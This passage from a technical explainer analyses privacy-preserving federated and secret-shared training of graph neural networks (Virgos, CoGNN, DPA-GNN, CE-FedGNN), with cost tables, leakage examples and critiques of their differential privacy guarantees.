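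To rearrange a list secretly, the companies again use random numbers from a helper. Let σ be the rearrangement and X the bank's list. The helper gives the social network a random rearrangement π, gives the bank a random list U, and splits πU between them. The bank sends X − U and the social network sends σπ⁻¹, both of which look random. The companies can then compute shares of

σX = σ(X − U) + (σπ⁻¹)(πU)

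after a single round of messages. One pass through the graph takes eight rounds, and its traffic grows with the number of edges instead of the square of the number of nodes. With 5,000 nodes and an average of one edge per node, it needed 2.8 MB in place of 626 MB.

The helper receives no data, but it must not collude with either company. If it told the bank π, the bank could work out σ from the message it received and rebuild the graph from the rearrangements. The social network could read the bank's list if the helper told it U. Zheng and colleagues note that the companies could generate the random numbers themselves with other protocols, but their tests use the helper.

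### What Virgos costs

The table shows results for a two-layer GCN trained for 300 epochs with Adam, a common training method that adapts the step size for each weight. "Plaintext" means ordinary training without protection.

| Dataset | Time per epoch | Traffic per epoch | Accuracy, Virgos | Accuracy, plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5.55 s | 0.33 GB | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| Citeseer | 8.35 s | 0.56 GB | 65.1% | 65.4% |
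| PubMed | 24.45 s | 1.27 GB | 75.2% | 74.5% |

Plain gradient descent is slightly cheaper, at 4.20 seconds and 0.31 GB per epoch for Cora.

All 300 epochs on Cora would take about 28 minutes and 98 GB of traffic. Each epoch needs about ten times as much time and traffic as a round of encrypted FedGCN on the same dataset. The machines and the division of the data differ, so this ratio is only a rough guide to the extra time and traffic needed to hide all the intermediate results.

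These times also depend on a delay of only 0.022 milliseconds between the two companies' computers, which means they are practically next to each other. When Zheng and colleagues raised the delay to 50 milliseconds, which is more realistic for companies in different cities, an epoch on Cora took 16.72 seconds because every multiplication and every ReLU has to wait for messages to arrive.

On a graph as small as Cora, the decomposition reduced the time per epoch by only 30% compared with the full matrix, because the rest of the network takes the same time either way. On the larger PubMed graph, with 19,717 nodes, training with the full matrix ran out of memory at over 28 GB, while Virgos needed 2.7 GB.

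### Several banks with parts of one graph

The banks in the running example each have some of the nodes and some of the edges. *CoGNN*, by Zou, Liu and colleagues, describes a system for this case. Each bank splits its customers' vectors into two shares, keeps one and gives the other to its partners. Each pair of banks then jointly computes what passes along the edges between them. Bank A never receives the sum of b's neighbours, so it can't subtract anything from that sum.

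Much of the speedup comes from reordering a calculation. A GNN layer computes AHW, and the banks can multiply H by W before multiplying by the graph matrix A. In Cora's first layer, this gives the same result while sending 16 numbers along each edge instead of 1,433. Together with a change in how the banks scale the edges, it made an epoch 13 to 21 times as fast. The model was almost as accurate as one trained on the pooled graph. Its accuracy was up to 3.87 percentage points higher than that of federated training that ignores edges between banks when there were two banks, and up to 11.06 points higher when there were five. The gain was larger with five because randomly dividing the graph among more banks cuts more edges.

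Zou and colleagues assume that no banks collude, arguing that collusion would put the colluders' own data at risk. The assumption matters when there are more than two banks. To add up the gradients, the system sends one share of each bank's gradient to one chosen bank and the other share to another. If these two banks collude, they can combine the shares and recover every other bank's individual gradient, which is what GRAIN and similar attacks need.

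| System | Who has the data | What the participants learn about the graph | Traffic per epoch on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecGNN* | One owner, who sends shares to three servers | Number of nodes, length of the longest neighbour list | 0.30 GB by its own figures, 18.99 GB according to Zheng and colleagues |
| *CoGNN*, optimised | Banks with parts of one graph | Each bank's number of nodes and internal edges; both ends know a cross-client edge | 0.82 GB, according to Zheng and colleagues |
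| Virgos | One company with the edges, one with the features | Number of nodes, edges and features | 0.31 GB |

*Panther* (2025) is a more recent framework that covers training as well as predictions, for owners who use cloud servers.

Many other systems protect only inference, the use of a finished model. One is *CryptGNN*. Sen and colleagues state that they do not address the privacy of training because they assume the model's owner trains it on private machines. A customer can then submit a graph without showing it to the owner or the cloud servers, and the data stay safe even if all servers but one collude. This protection is stronger than that of any system in the table, but it does not help banks that want to build a model together. *Mapp* (2026) also covers only inference, as do OblivGNN, LinGCN and Penguin, according to Zheng and colleagues.

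### How much of the shape has to stay public

The running time of a system that skips the empty entries of a matrix depends on how many it skips. In *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Damie, Peter and colleagues (2025) conclude that every efficient method of this kind must make some information about the number of non-zero entries public. Designers can choose only how much of this information to reveal.

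Virgos makes the total number of edges public, and Zheng and colleagues argue that a general statistic of this kind does not endanger any particular node or edge. That is reasonable for a single training run. But suppose the companies add one customer and train again, and the total rises from 5,429 to 5,432. If nothing else has changed, the bank knows that the new customer has three links. The social network could prevent this by adding zero-weight edges until the total is a round number. For Cora, rounding up to 6,000 would add about 11% to the number of edges.

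Padding every row to the maximum length reveals less about individual rows than publishing their lengths, but a few very long rows can make the padded matrix extremely large. Damie and colleagues describe a book-ratings dataset in which 90% of the rows have fewer than 10 entries and the longest has nearly 10,000. Padding all rows to that length would make the sparse matrix almost as large as the full one. They propose sorting the rows by length, dividing them into groups, and padding each group to its own maximum, so that only the longest 1% of rows are padded to the overall maximum. On a film-ratings dataset, this doubled the memory needed, whereas padding every row to the overall maximum multiplied it by nearly 100.

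They also suggest that data owners submit their rows anonymously, so that the servers see each row's length but not its owner. In a town's payment network, this would protect ordinary customers better than unusual ones. If only one row has 10,000 links, anyone who knows the town can guess that it belongs to the supermarket.

### Matching customers before training starts

Virgos takes two tables whose rows already describe the same people in the same order, so the companies have to match their customers beforehand. They learn something from that match no matter how well they protect the training.

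If both companies scramble identifiers such as phone numbers with the same public function before exchanging them, either can recover the other's numbers by scrambling every possible phone number and looking up the results. Private set intersection prevents this by having each company add its own secret. In a common version, both companies convert a given identifier to the same number, and each raises that number to its own secret power, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime.

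Suppose a customer's number is 4, the shop's secret power is 3, the financial platform's is 5, and each company keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The shop computes 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 18, which the platform raises to the fifth power to get 3. The platform computes 4⁵ = 1,024 and sends the remainder, 12, which the shop raises to the third power, also getting 3. The results agree because the order of the two powers doesn't matter. If another customer has the number 2 and shops there without using the platform, the result is 16, which matches nothing on the platform's list. With a prime hundreds of digits long in place of 23, neither company can work out the other's secret power or test guesses without the other's help.

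The output is the list of customers they have in common, so the platform learns which of its users shop there, and the shop learns which of its customers use the platform. This may be harmless for a large shop. If the second company is a debt adviser or a clinic, being on its list is itself sensitive, and the platform learns it before training starts. Each company usually learns the length of the other's list too. A company can also add a non-customer's identifier to its own list to find out whether that person is on the other one.

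Some versions of private set intersection hide the matches and give the companies only secret shares of a yes-or-no marker for each record. Training would then have to include the unmatched records and multiply them by a hidden zero. This takes more computation, but neither company learns which customers they have in common.

### Lists of boundary nodes and changed nodes

In *CoGNN*, both banks know the two customers and the weight of every cross-client edge between them, which for payments reveals nothing new.

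When the banks work through a server, however, a request from bank A for the encrypted vectors of c and d lets the server learn that both deal with someone at bank A. FedGCN's encrypted sums can leak in the same way. If each bank sends ciphertexts only for nodes that have neighbours there, the server can see from bank B's ciphertext labelled "a" that a deals with someone at bank B. To hide this, every bank would have to send a ciphertext for every node, using an encrypted zero for nodes with no neighbours at that bank. With ten banks and a graph the size of Cora, that would be 27,080 encrypted vectors.

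Updates to the graph create a similar leak. A bank can save traffic by sending new ciphertexts only for customers whose records have changed, but the server can then see which customers were recently active. Training on small groups of nodes also reveals which nodes are in each group. *SecGNN*, *CoGNN* and Virgos avoid this by running the whole graph through the network in every epoch.

Using the trained model can also leak information. In *SecGNN*, the owner gives the servers the identifier of the node it wants to classify, which reveals which customer it is interested in. The customer's neighbours stay hidden, so the servers have to compute the first layer for every node. On Cora, one prediction took 25 seconds and 0.4 GB. Asking about many customers at once reduces the time and data needed for each, and makes it harder to tell which of them prompted the request.

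### Working backwards from the agreed output

When the parties train entirely on secret shares and do not collude, none of them sees the gradients, neighbour sums or embeddings, so attacks that use these values fail. The parties still receive the agreed output, which can be enough to recover a record.

In *CoGNN*, each bank receives the trained weights and the predictions for its own customers. Suppose banks A and B train a one-layer network in this way on the four-customer graph, and the weights turn out to be those of the first worked example, with the columns (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 2). Customer a's neighbour sum of (1, 2, 1) gives the scores 0 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 27% and 73%. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, and this is the difference between the two scores. From the weights, bank A knows that

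3 · overdrafts − 2 · loans = 1

where both are counts among a's neighbours. Customer a has two neighbours, so each count is 0, 1 or 2, and only one loan and one overdraft fit. Bank A's own customer b has been overdrawn and has no loan. Customer c at bank B must therefore have a loan and no overdraft, although bank A saw nothing but random shares until the very end.

A second layer would mix in more customers and make this harder. The banks can also agree on a smaller output. Virgos leaves the weights in shares, and *CoGNN* can make predictions with shared weights too. If bank A received only the more probable class for a, it would know only that 3 · overdrafts is greater than 2 · loans. All four combinations of loan and overdraft would remain possible for c, even if bank A knew the weights.

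Each further answer weakens that protection. If bank A changes b's record to show a loan and no overdraft and asks for a's class again, the second class is more probable only if c has been overdrawn and has no loan. The false record is hidden just as the true ones are, so the computation cannot detect it. Damie and colleagues exclude false inputs from their guarantees, and Zheng and colleagues leave it to other methods, such as differential privacy, to limit what can be inferred from the results.

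## Adding noise to what has to be revealed

Even when two banks train entirely on secret shares, bank A can deduce customer c's loan from the agreed result. To limit what a result reveals, the parties have to change it, usually by adding random noise. Differential privacy is the standard way of deciding how much noise to add.

### A limit that holds for any attacker

Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Private Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A randomised calculation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs O,

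Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Any output is therefore almost as likely without the record as with it. The number ε is the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If δ is zero, seeing the output can raise an attacker's estimate of the odds that the record was included by a factor of at most e^ε. The table shows the effect on an attacker who starts out believing there is a 1% chance that the record was included.

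| ε | Largest change in the odds | Suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 times | 36% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, and later calculations on the output cannot weaken it unless they use the private data again. If the parties release several results about the same data, the privacy losses add up.

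The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity S, the largest change that one record can make to the output, measured as the length of the difference between the two outputs. For Gaussian noise, a standard deviation of

σ = S · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

in each number is enough. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times S.

### One payment or one customer

In a graph, the protected record can be an edge or a node. Under edge-level privacy, the two graphs being compared differ by one edge, while under node-level privacy they differ by one node, including its features, label and all its edges. The four-customer graph shows how much more can change when the difference is a node rather than an edge.

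| Customer | Neighbour sum | Without the link b–d | Without customer b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| b | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | none |
| c | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1) |
| d | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

Removing the link b–d changes two of the sums. If all twelve numbers are written as one list, the change has length √3, about 1.7. Removing customer b takes (0, 1, 1) out of three sums and deletes b's own sum, a change of length √15, about 3.9. Hiding the customer therefore takes more than twice as much noise as hiding the payment.

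The guarantee also has to cover the worst case, not just this graph. A customer with a thousand neighbours appears in a thousand sums, and a feature such as an account balance could be any size. Without limits on the number of neighbours and the size of features, no finite amount of noise would be enough.

The usual way to limit the size of the vectors is to scale each one to length 1, which turns x_b = (0, 1, 1) into (0, 0.71, 0.71). One edge can then change the sums by at most √2, however many links its two nodes have. For ε = 1, the noise still has a standard deviation of 6.9 in every entry, which is large enough to hide a sum over a handful of neighbours. A model can still learn from such sums if it has enough of them to average out the noise.

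Node-level privacy also needs a limit on the number of neighbours. Jia and colleagues drop some of a node's edges if it has more than D, and put the sensitivity at √(2(D + 1)). Cora's most connected node has 169 edges, which gives a sensitivity of 18.4. A limit of 5 lowers it to 3.5. However, the limit removes edges from the graph, and the best compromise varied widely in their tests. It left 80% of the nodes untouched on Cora, but only 20% on a dense graph of Reddit posts.

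Their formula counts only the neighbour sums that include a user's own vector. They assume that users cannot make others follow or unfollow them, so a user's own neighbour sum stays the same. But a payment involves two parties, and deleting a bank customer also deletes that customer's own sum. With scaled vectors, this raises the sensitivity to √(D² + D), which is about 5.5 when the neighbour limit D is 5 and about 170 when it is 169.

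### Noise in every layer

Noisy aggregation applies these ideas to each layer of a GNN. In the version that Wu and colleagues study, a node scales each neighbour's vector and its own to length 1, multiplies them by the weights and combines them. It then adds fresh Gaussian noise to every entry of the combined vector before applying ReLU. A company that holds the graph could send the resulting embeddings to the label holder.

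The noise is present during prediction as well as training. This matters because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the standard method of private training adds noise only to gradients. That limits what the finished weights reveal about the training data, but it doesn't protect the graph the model uses to make predictions.

They prove a limit for every attack that tries to decide whether two particular nodes share an edge. The chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing a real link is at least

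1 − √(1 − exp(−C · Σ‖W_l‖² / σ²))

where ‖W_l‖ is the most that the weights of layer l can stretch a vector. The constant C is 1 for a GCN and 4 for a graph attention network. A perfect attack would have a total of 0, and an attacker who ignores the embeddings and guesses has a total of 1. For two layers whose weights stretch nothing by more than a factor of 1, the formula gives these minimum totals:

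| Noise σ | GCN | Attention network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

An attention network needs twice as much noise for the same protection. Extra layers weaken the limit, since each adds a term to the sum. The limit also covers only one pass through the network. A label holder that received nearly the same embedding a hundred times, with new noise each time, could average the copies and cut the noise to a tenth.

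Another way to protect edges is randomised response, which flips each entry of the adjacency matrix with a fixed probability. Flipping 1% of the entries gives ε = 4.6. On Cora, this adds about seven false links for every real one. In preliminary comparisons, Wu and colleagues found that noisy aggregation usually balances privacy and accuracy better.

### When an attack fails but the guarantee is empty

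Wu and colleagues tested noisy aggregation against the attack that infers a link when two embeddings point in similar directions. In some runs they held the stretch of each layer close to 1. With a noise level σ of 0.01 or 0.05, the attack still had some success, mainly when embeddings had few entries. Embeddings with more entries gave more privacy and less accuracy. This is expected because each entry adds noise while the length of the signal stays fixed. At σ = 0.05, the noise has a length of about 0.3 in an embedding of 32 entries and 1.6 in one of 1,024.

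In other runs, they did not limit the size of the weights and used a noise level of 1, 2 or 4. With embeddings of more than 1,024 numbers, the attack's AUC on Cora fell below 0.6, close to random guessing, while the model still classified over 70% of the papers correctly.

The noise may protect privacy less than these results suggest, because training can respond to it by making the weights larger. If both layers stretch vectors tenfold, the limit at σ = 4 drops from 0.66 to about 0.000002, which rules out practically nothing. The failed attack compares directions with one fixed formula and does not use the weights. The model's later layers can still identify the class of most papers from the same noisy vectors, so the vectors retain a good deal of information, and a better-informed attacker might use it to find the links. Wu and colleagues conclude that the result casts doubt on this attack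 as a way of auditing private embeddings. The attack can disprove a claim of privacy if it succeeds, but it cannot confirm one, because a different method might still work.

### Noise on gradients

Clients can also add noise to their updates. Wei and colleagues added Laplace noise to the gradients that GraphDLG uses to reconstruct molecules. More noise made the attack clearly worse at identifying atom types, but only slightly worse at recovering the bonds.

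A likely reason is that GraphDLG gets the bonds from a decoder trained on other molecules. If noise changes the gradients in the earlier example from (0.6, 0.3) and 0.3 to (0.7, 0.2) and 0.4, the decoder receives the embedding (1.75, 0.5) instead of (2, 1). The decoder can still turn this into a plausible molecule, because it has learned what molecules usually look like. But the attacker has to find the atoms by solving equations built from the noisy gradients, and errors carry over from one layer to the next.

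Differential privacy limits what an attacker learns from the client's own data, but it might not stop the decoder's guesses, because an attacker who already knows that carbon atoms tend to form rings can still use that knowledge. Wei and colleagues describe the noise by its variance rather than by a value of ε, so their tests do not show which formal guarantee would protect the bonds.

### Splitting the noise among the clients

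If ten banks each add noise to their own update before sending it, each has to use the full standard deviation σ. The variances add, so the sum of the updates has noise of √10 · σ, or about 3.2σ. A trusted server could add noise of σ once to the exact sum, but it would see every bank's update.

Encrypted aggregation avoids this choice. Each bank adds noise with variance σ²/10 to its update, then masks or encrypts the result. The noise from the ten banks adds up to variance σ², the same as the trusted server would have added. One bank's noise would be too small to protect its update, but nobody sees that update alone. Encryption therefore lets the banks add less noise, which still limits what the decrypted total reveals.

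Colluding banks know their own noise and can subtract it. If three of the ten do so, 70% of the noise variance remains and the privacy loss rises by about 20%. To allow for this, every bank can add noise with variance σ²/7 instead of σ²/10. With only two banks, each must assume that the other will subtract its own noise, so both have to add the full σ², as they would without splitting.

### DPA-GNN

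Jia and colleagues use this combination in DPA-GNN, a method for training a GNN on a network in which every node is a separate user. The server that wants the model is untrusted, and at least two other parties, such as cloud companies, help with the calculation. The tests use three of these parties. The method assumes that all participants are honest-but-curious and that users can send messages anonymously.

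1. Each user drops edges above the limit and adds a random number of dummy links.
2. For every neighbour, the user prepares a message with the neighbour's identifier as the address and the user's own feature vector as the content. In the four-customer graph, b would prepare messages addressed to a, c and d. Dummy messages contain only zeros.
3. The user splits the content into two secret shares and sends them anonymously to two of the three parties, chosen at random.
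4. Each party adds up the shares that have the same address, then adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²/3.
5. Each user collects the results for their own address and adds them, which gives a noisy neighbour sum. The user divides it by the number of links, including dummies, and uses it as the content for the next layer.
6. After the last layer, the server receives the sums for all users and trains a small network on them. Users no longer need to be online.

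Labels travel in the same way. The parties only add, so they avoid the multiplications that make secure computation slow. They can see each message's address, so three messages to b would reveal that b has three neighbours. The dummy links and the random choice of parties hide this number with a privacy loss of 1.25. The features and labels have their own losses, ε_h and ε_y, and Jia and colleagues state a node-level guarantee of (1.25 + ε_h + ε_y, 2δ).

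The table gives accuracy at different total losses. For comparison, it includes an ordinary GCN and the best of three methods in which users add all the noise themselves. Jia and colleagues extended those three methods so that they too protect features, edges and labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary GCN | DPA-GNN, ε = 2 | DPA-GNN, ε = 4 | DPA-GNN, ε = 10 | Users' own noise, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
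| Cora | 88.1% | 27.1% | 66.8% | 78.4% | 30.3% |
| CiteSeer | 76.5% | 24.9% | 44.8% | 60.5% | 20.7% |
| LastFM | 88.1% | 41.6% | 80.3% | 83.8% | 20.3% |
| Facebook | 93.8% | 54.8% | 81.1% | 86.1% | 30.9% |
| Amazon | 88.0% | 46.2% | 82.6% | 85.9% | 37.1% |
| Reddit | 97.1% | 91.2% | 96.0% | 96.3% | out of memory |

At ε = 2, accuracy on Cora is no better than always guessing the largest class would give. Accuracy on Reddit, where a post has 367 neighbours on average, falls very little.

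On Reddit, each user sends and receives 4.9 MB, compared with 22 kB without protection, and each party sends the server 1.35 GB. Multiplying by the full adjacency matrix under secret sharing in every round of training would require about 500,000 GB of traffic per party. Keeping a random selection of the features reduces traffic further, and using 50 of Reddit's 602 features lowered accuracy at ε = 8 from 96.2% to 96.0%. The published running times are only a lower bound, since they come from runs without noise, secret sharing, clipping or dummy links. The run on Reddit took about an hour, compared with less than two minutes for an ordinary GCN.

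If two of the three parties collude, they can read about a third of the messages because they hold both shares of each. Splitting the content into three shares would prevent this. The colluders can also remove two thirds of the noise variance, which raises the privacy loss from the noisy sums by 73%.

### Later layers use the links again

DPA-GNN adds noise only in the first layer. Jia and colleagues argue that the later layers need none because they only process results that are already private. But this holds only if the later layers make no further use of the private data, and they do use it, because users send their vectors along their real links in every layer.

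In the four-customer graph, the second-layer sums for a and d both consist of the noisy vectors of b and c, so the server receives exactly the same vector for a and d. If b and d had never dealt with each other, the two vectors would almost certainly differ. Differential privacy with a small δ does not allow removing one relationship to change the probability of a match from one to almost zero, whatever the value of ε. The stated guarantee therefore does not cover the final embeddings of a network with more than one layer, and the main tests used between six and ten layers for the features.

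The accuracy results support the same conclusion. At ε = 4, features get 5% of the total privacy budget, or 0.2. Even with a limit of five neighbours, the formula then calls for noise with a standard deviation of about 84 in every entry, while no entry in a sum of five scaled vectors can exceed 5. Almost no feature information can survive this much noise, yet the model classifies two thirds of Cora's papers correctly. The noise probably works as a set of random tags. Passing these tags along real links makes them similar for nearby papers, which often belong to the same class. The model would then be learning from the graph structure that the noise was supposed to hide.

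Adding noise in every layer would close this gap, but each layer would use up part of the privacy budget. The comparison with users' own noise is therefore less favourable to DPA-GNN than it appears.

### Hiding an embedding among similar ones

Splitting the noise works only for sums. Banks that exchange individual embeddings of boundary nodes have to protect each one separately. Two embeddings of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, when they point in opposite directions, and ordinary differential privacy has to make even such a pair hard to distinguish.

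Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Graph Neural Networks*, settle for a weaker promise. Their method, CE-FedGNN, lets banks train for many steps, 32 in most tests, between exchanges of embeddings. Each bank keeps a moving average of every embedding and adds Gaussian noise to it before sending. The privacy guarantee is metric differential privacy, which depends on the distance d between two possible inputs x and x′:

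Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Similar embeddings are hard to tell apart, and very different ones may be easy to tell apart. For two embeddings at most ρ apart, R′ releases and noise σ₀, Guo and colleagues prove that the total privacy loss is

ε(ρ) = min over α > 1 of [ R′αρ² / (2σ₀²) + ln((α − 1)/α) − ln(δα)/(α − 1) ]

Here ε(ρ) is the whole exponent, with the distance already included. The first term measures how far apart the two noisy distributions are and grows with every release. The other two convert this measure into ε and δ. Any α above 1 gives a valid limit, so one picks the α that gives the lowest. For 10 releases, σ₀ = 1 and δ = 0.00001:

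| Distance ρ | Best α | The three terms | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.70 − 0.07 + 0.68 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 34.8 − 0.85 + 14.8 | 49 |

A loss of 1.3 lets the odds change by a factor of about 4. A loss of 49 allows a factor with 22 digits, which is no protection. The result depends only on the ratio of ρ to σ₀, so lowering the loss at the full diameter to 1.3 would take 20 times as much noise. Exchanging embeddings a quarter as often would halve the noise needed for the same loss.

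### Whether near neighbours are enough

Guo and colleagues choose ρ by measuring how far each account's embedding is from its 50th nearest neighbour. They tested this on synthetic bank transfers because real data on money laundering are not public. The table gives the privacy loss at the distance that covers a given share of the accounts, for a dataset with 515,088 accounts and δ = 0.0001.

| Accounts covered | Distance ρ | Loss at σ₀ = 1 | Loss at σ₀ = 3 |
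|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.053 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.147 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 0.279 | 23.4 | 5.8 |
| All | 0.891 | 131.6 | 25.5 |

These values match the formula for about 200 releases per account. Guo and colleagues treat the 90% row as the main result. In that row, the odds can change by a factor of more than 20,000 at σ₀ = 1, even between an account and its near neighbours. The most isolated accounts have much less protection, and in a search for money laundering these may well be the accounts under suspicion.

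The noise levels in the accuracy tests also cannot be compared directly with those in the guarantee, which assumes embeddings of length 1, because the tests allowed lengths of up to 5. For an embedding of length 5, noise of 1 protects only as well as noise of 0.2 would at length 1, and the privacy loss in the 90% row would be about 96 instead of 10. In the tests, moderate noise had little effect on the model's accuracy, and stronger noise clearly reduced it. Even with fairly strong noise, the method remained competitive with federated training that ignores cross-client edges.

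Making a customer hard to distinguish from 50 neighbours may also hide little of interest. If all 50 have been overdrawn, an attacker who knows only that customer a is among them still learns that a has been overdrawn. Training makes neighbours more likely to share any attribute related to the label, because it moves accounts with the same label closer together. The guarantee would not prevent an attacker from recognising a group of fraudulent accounts and seeing that a belongs to it.

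A small change in the records need not produce a small distance between embeddings either. Suppose a's embedding is the average of its neighbours' features, scaled to length 1. With b and c as neighbours it is (0.41, 0.82, 0.41), and with c alone it is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The link to b moves the embedding by 0.52, more than three times the distance in the 90% row. With 10 releases and σ₀ = 1, the privacy loss for this link is 8.4, compared with 1.3 at a distance of 0.1. Edge-level privacy would have to cover such a change, but metric privacy covers it only if ρ is large enough.

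Guo and colleagues also tried to recover features from embeddings. Their attacker knows which bank the target belongs to and has some of the other banks' nodes and links. It searches for a feature vector whose embedding matches the one it received. The reconstructions became less accurate when each embedding combined more neighbours. In every setting, the error was larger than the average distance between a record and the closest 1% of other records, so the attacker would have got closer by guessing the record of a similar account.

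These tests varied the number of neighbours, and their noise level is not reported, so they provide evidence about aggregation but not about the added noise. The error is also averaged over all features, so an attacker could get most of them wrong and still infer the overdraft correctly.
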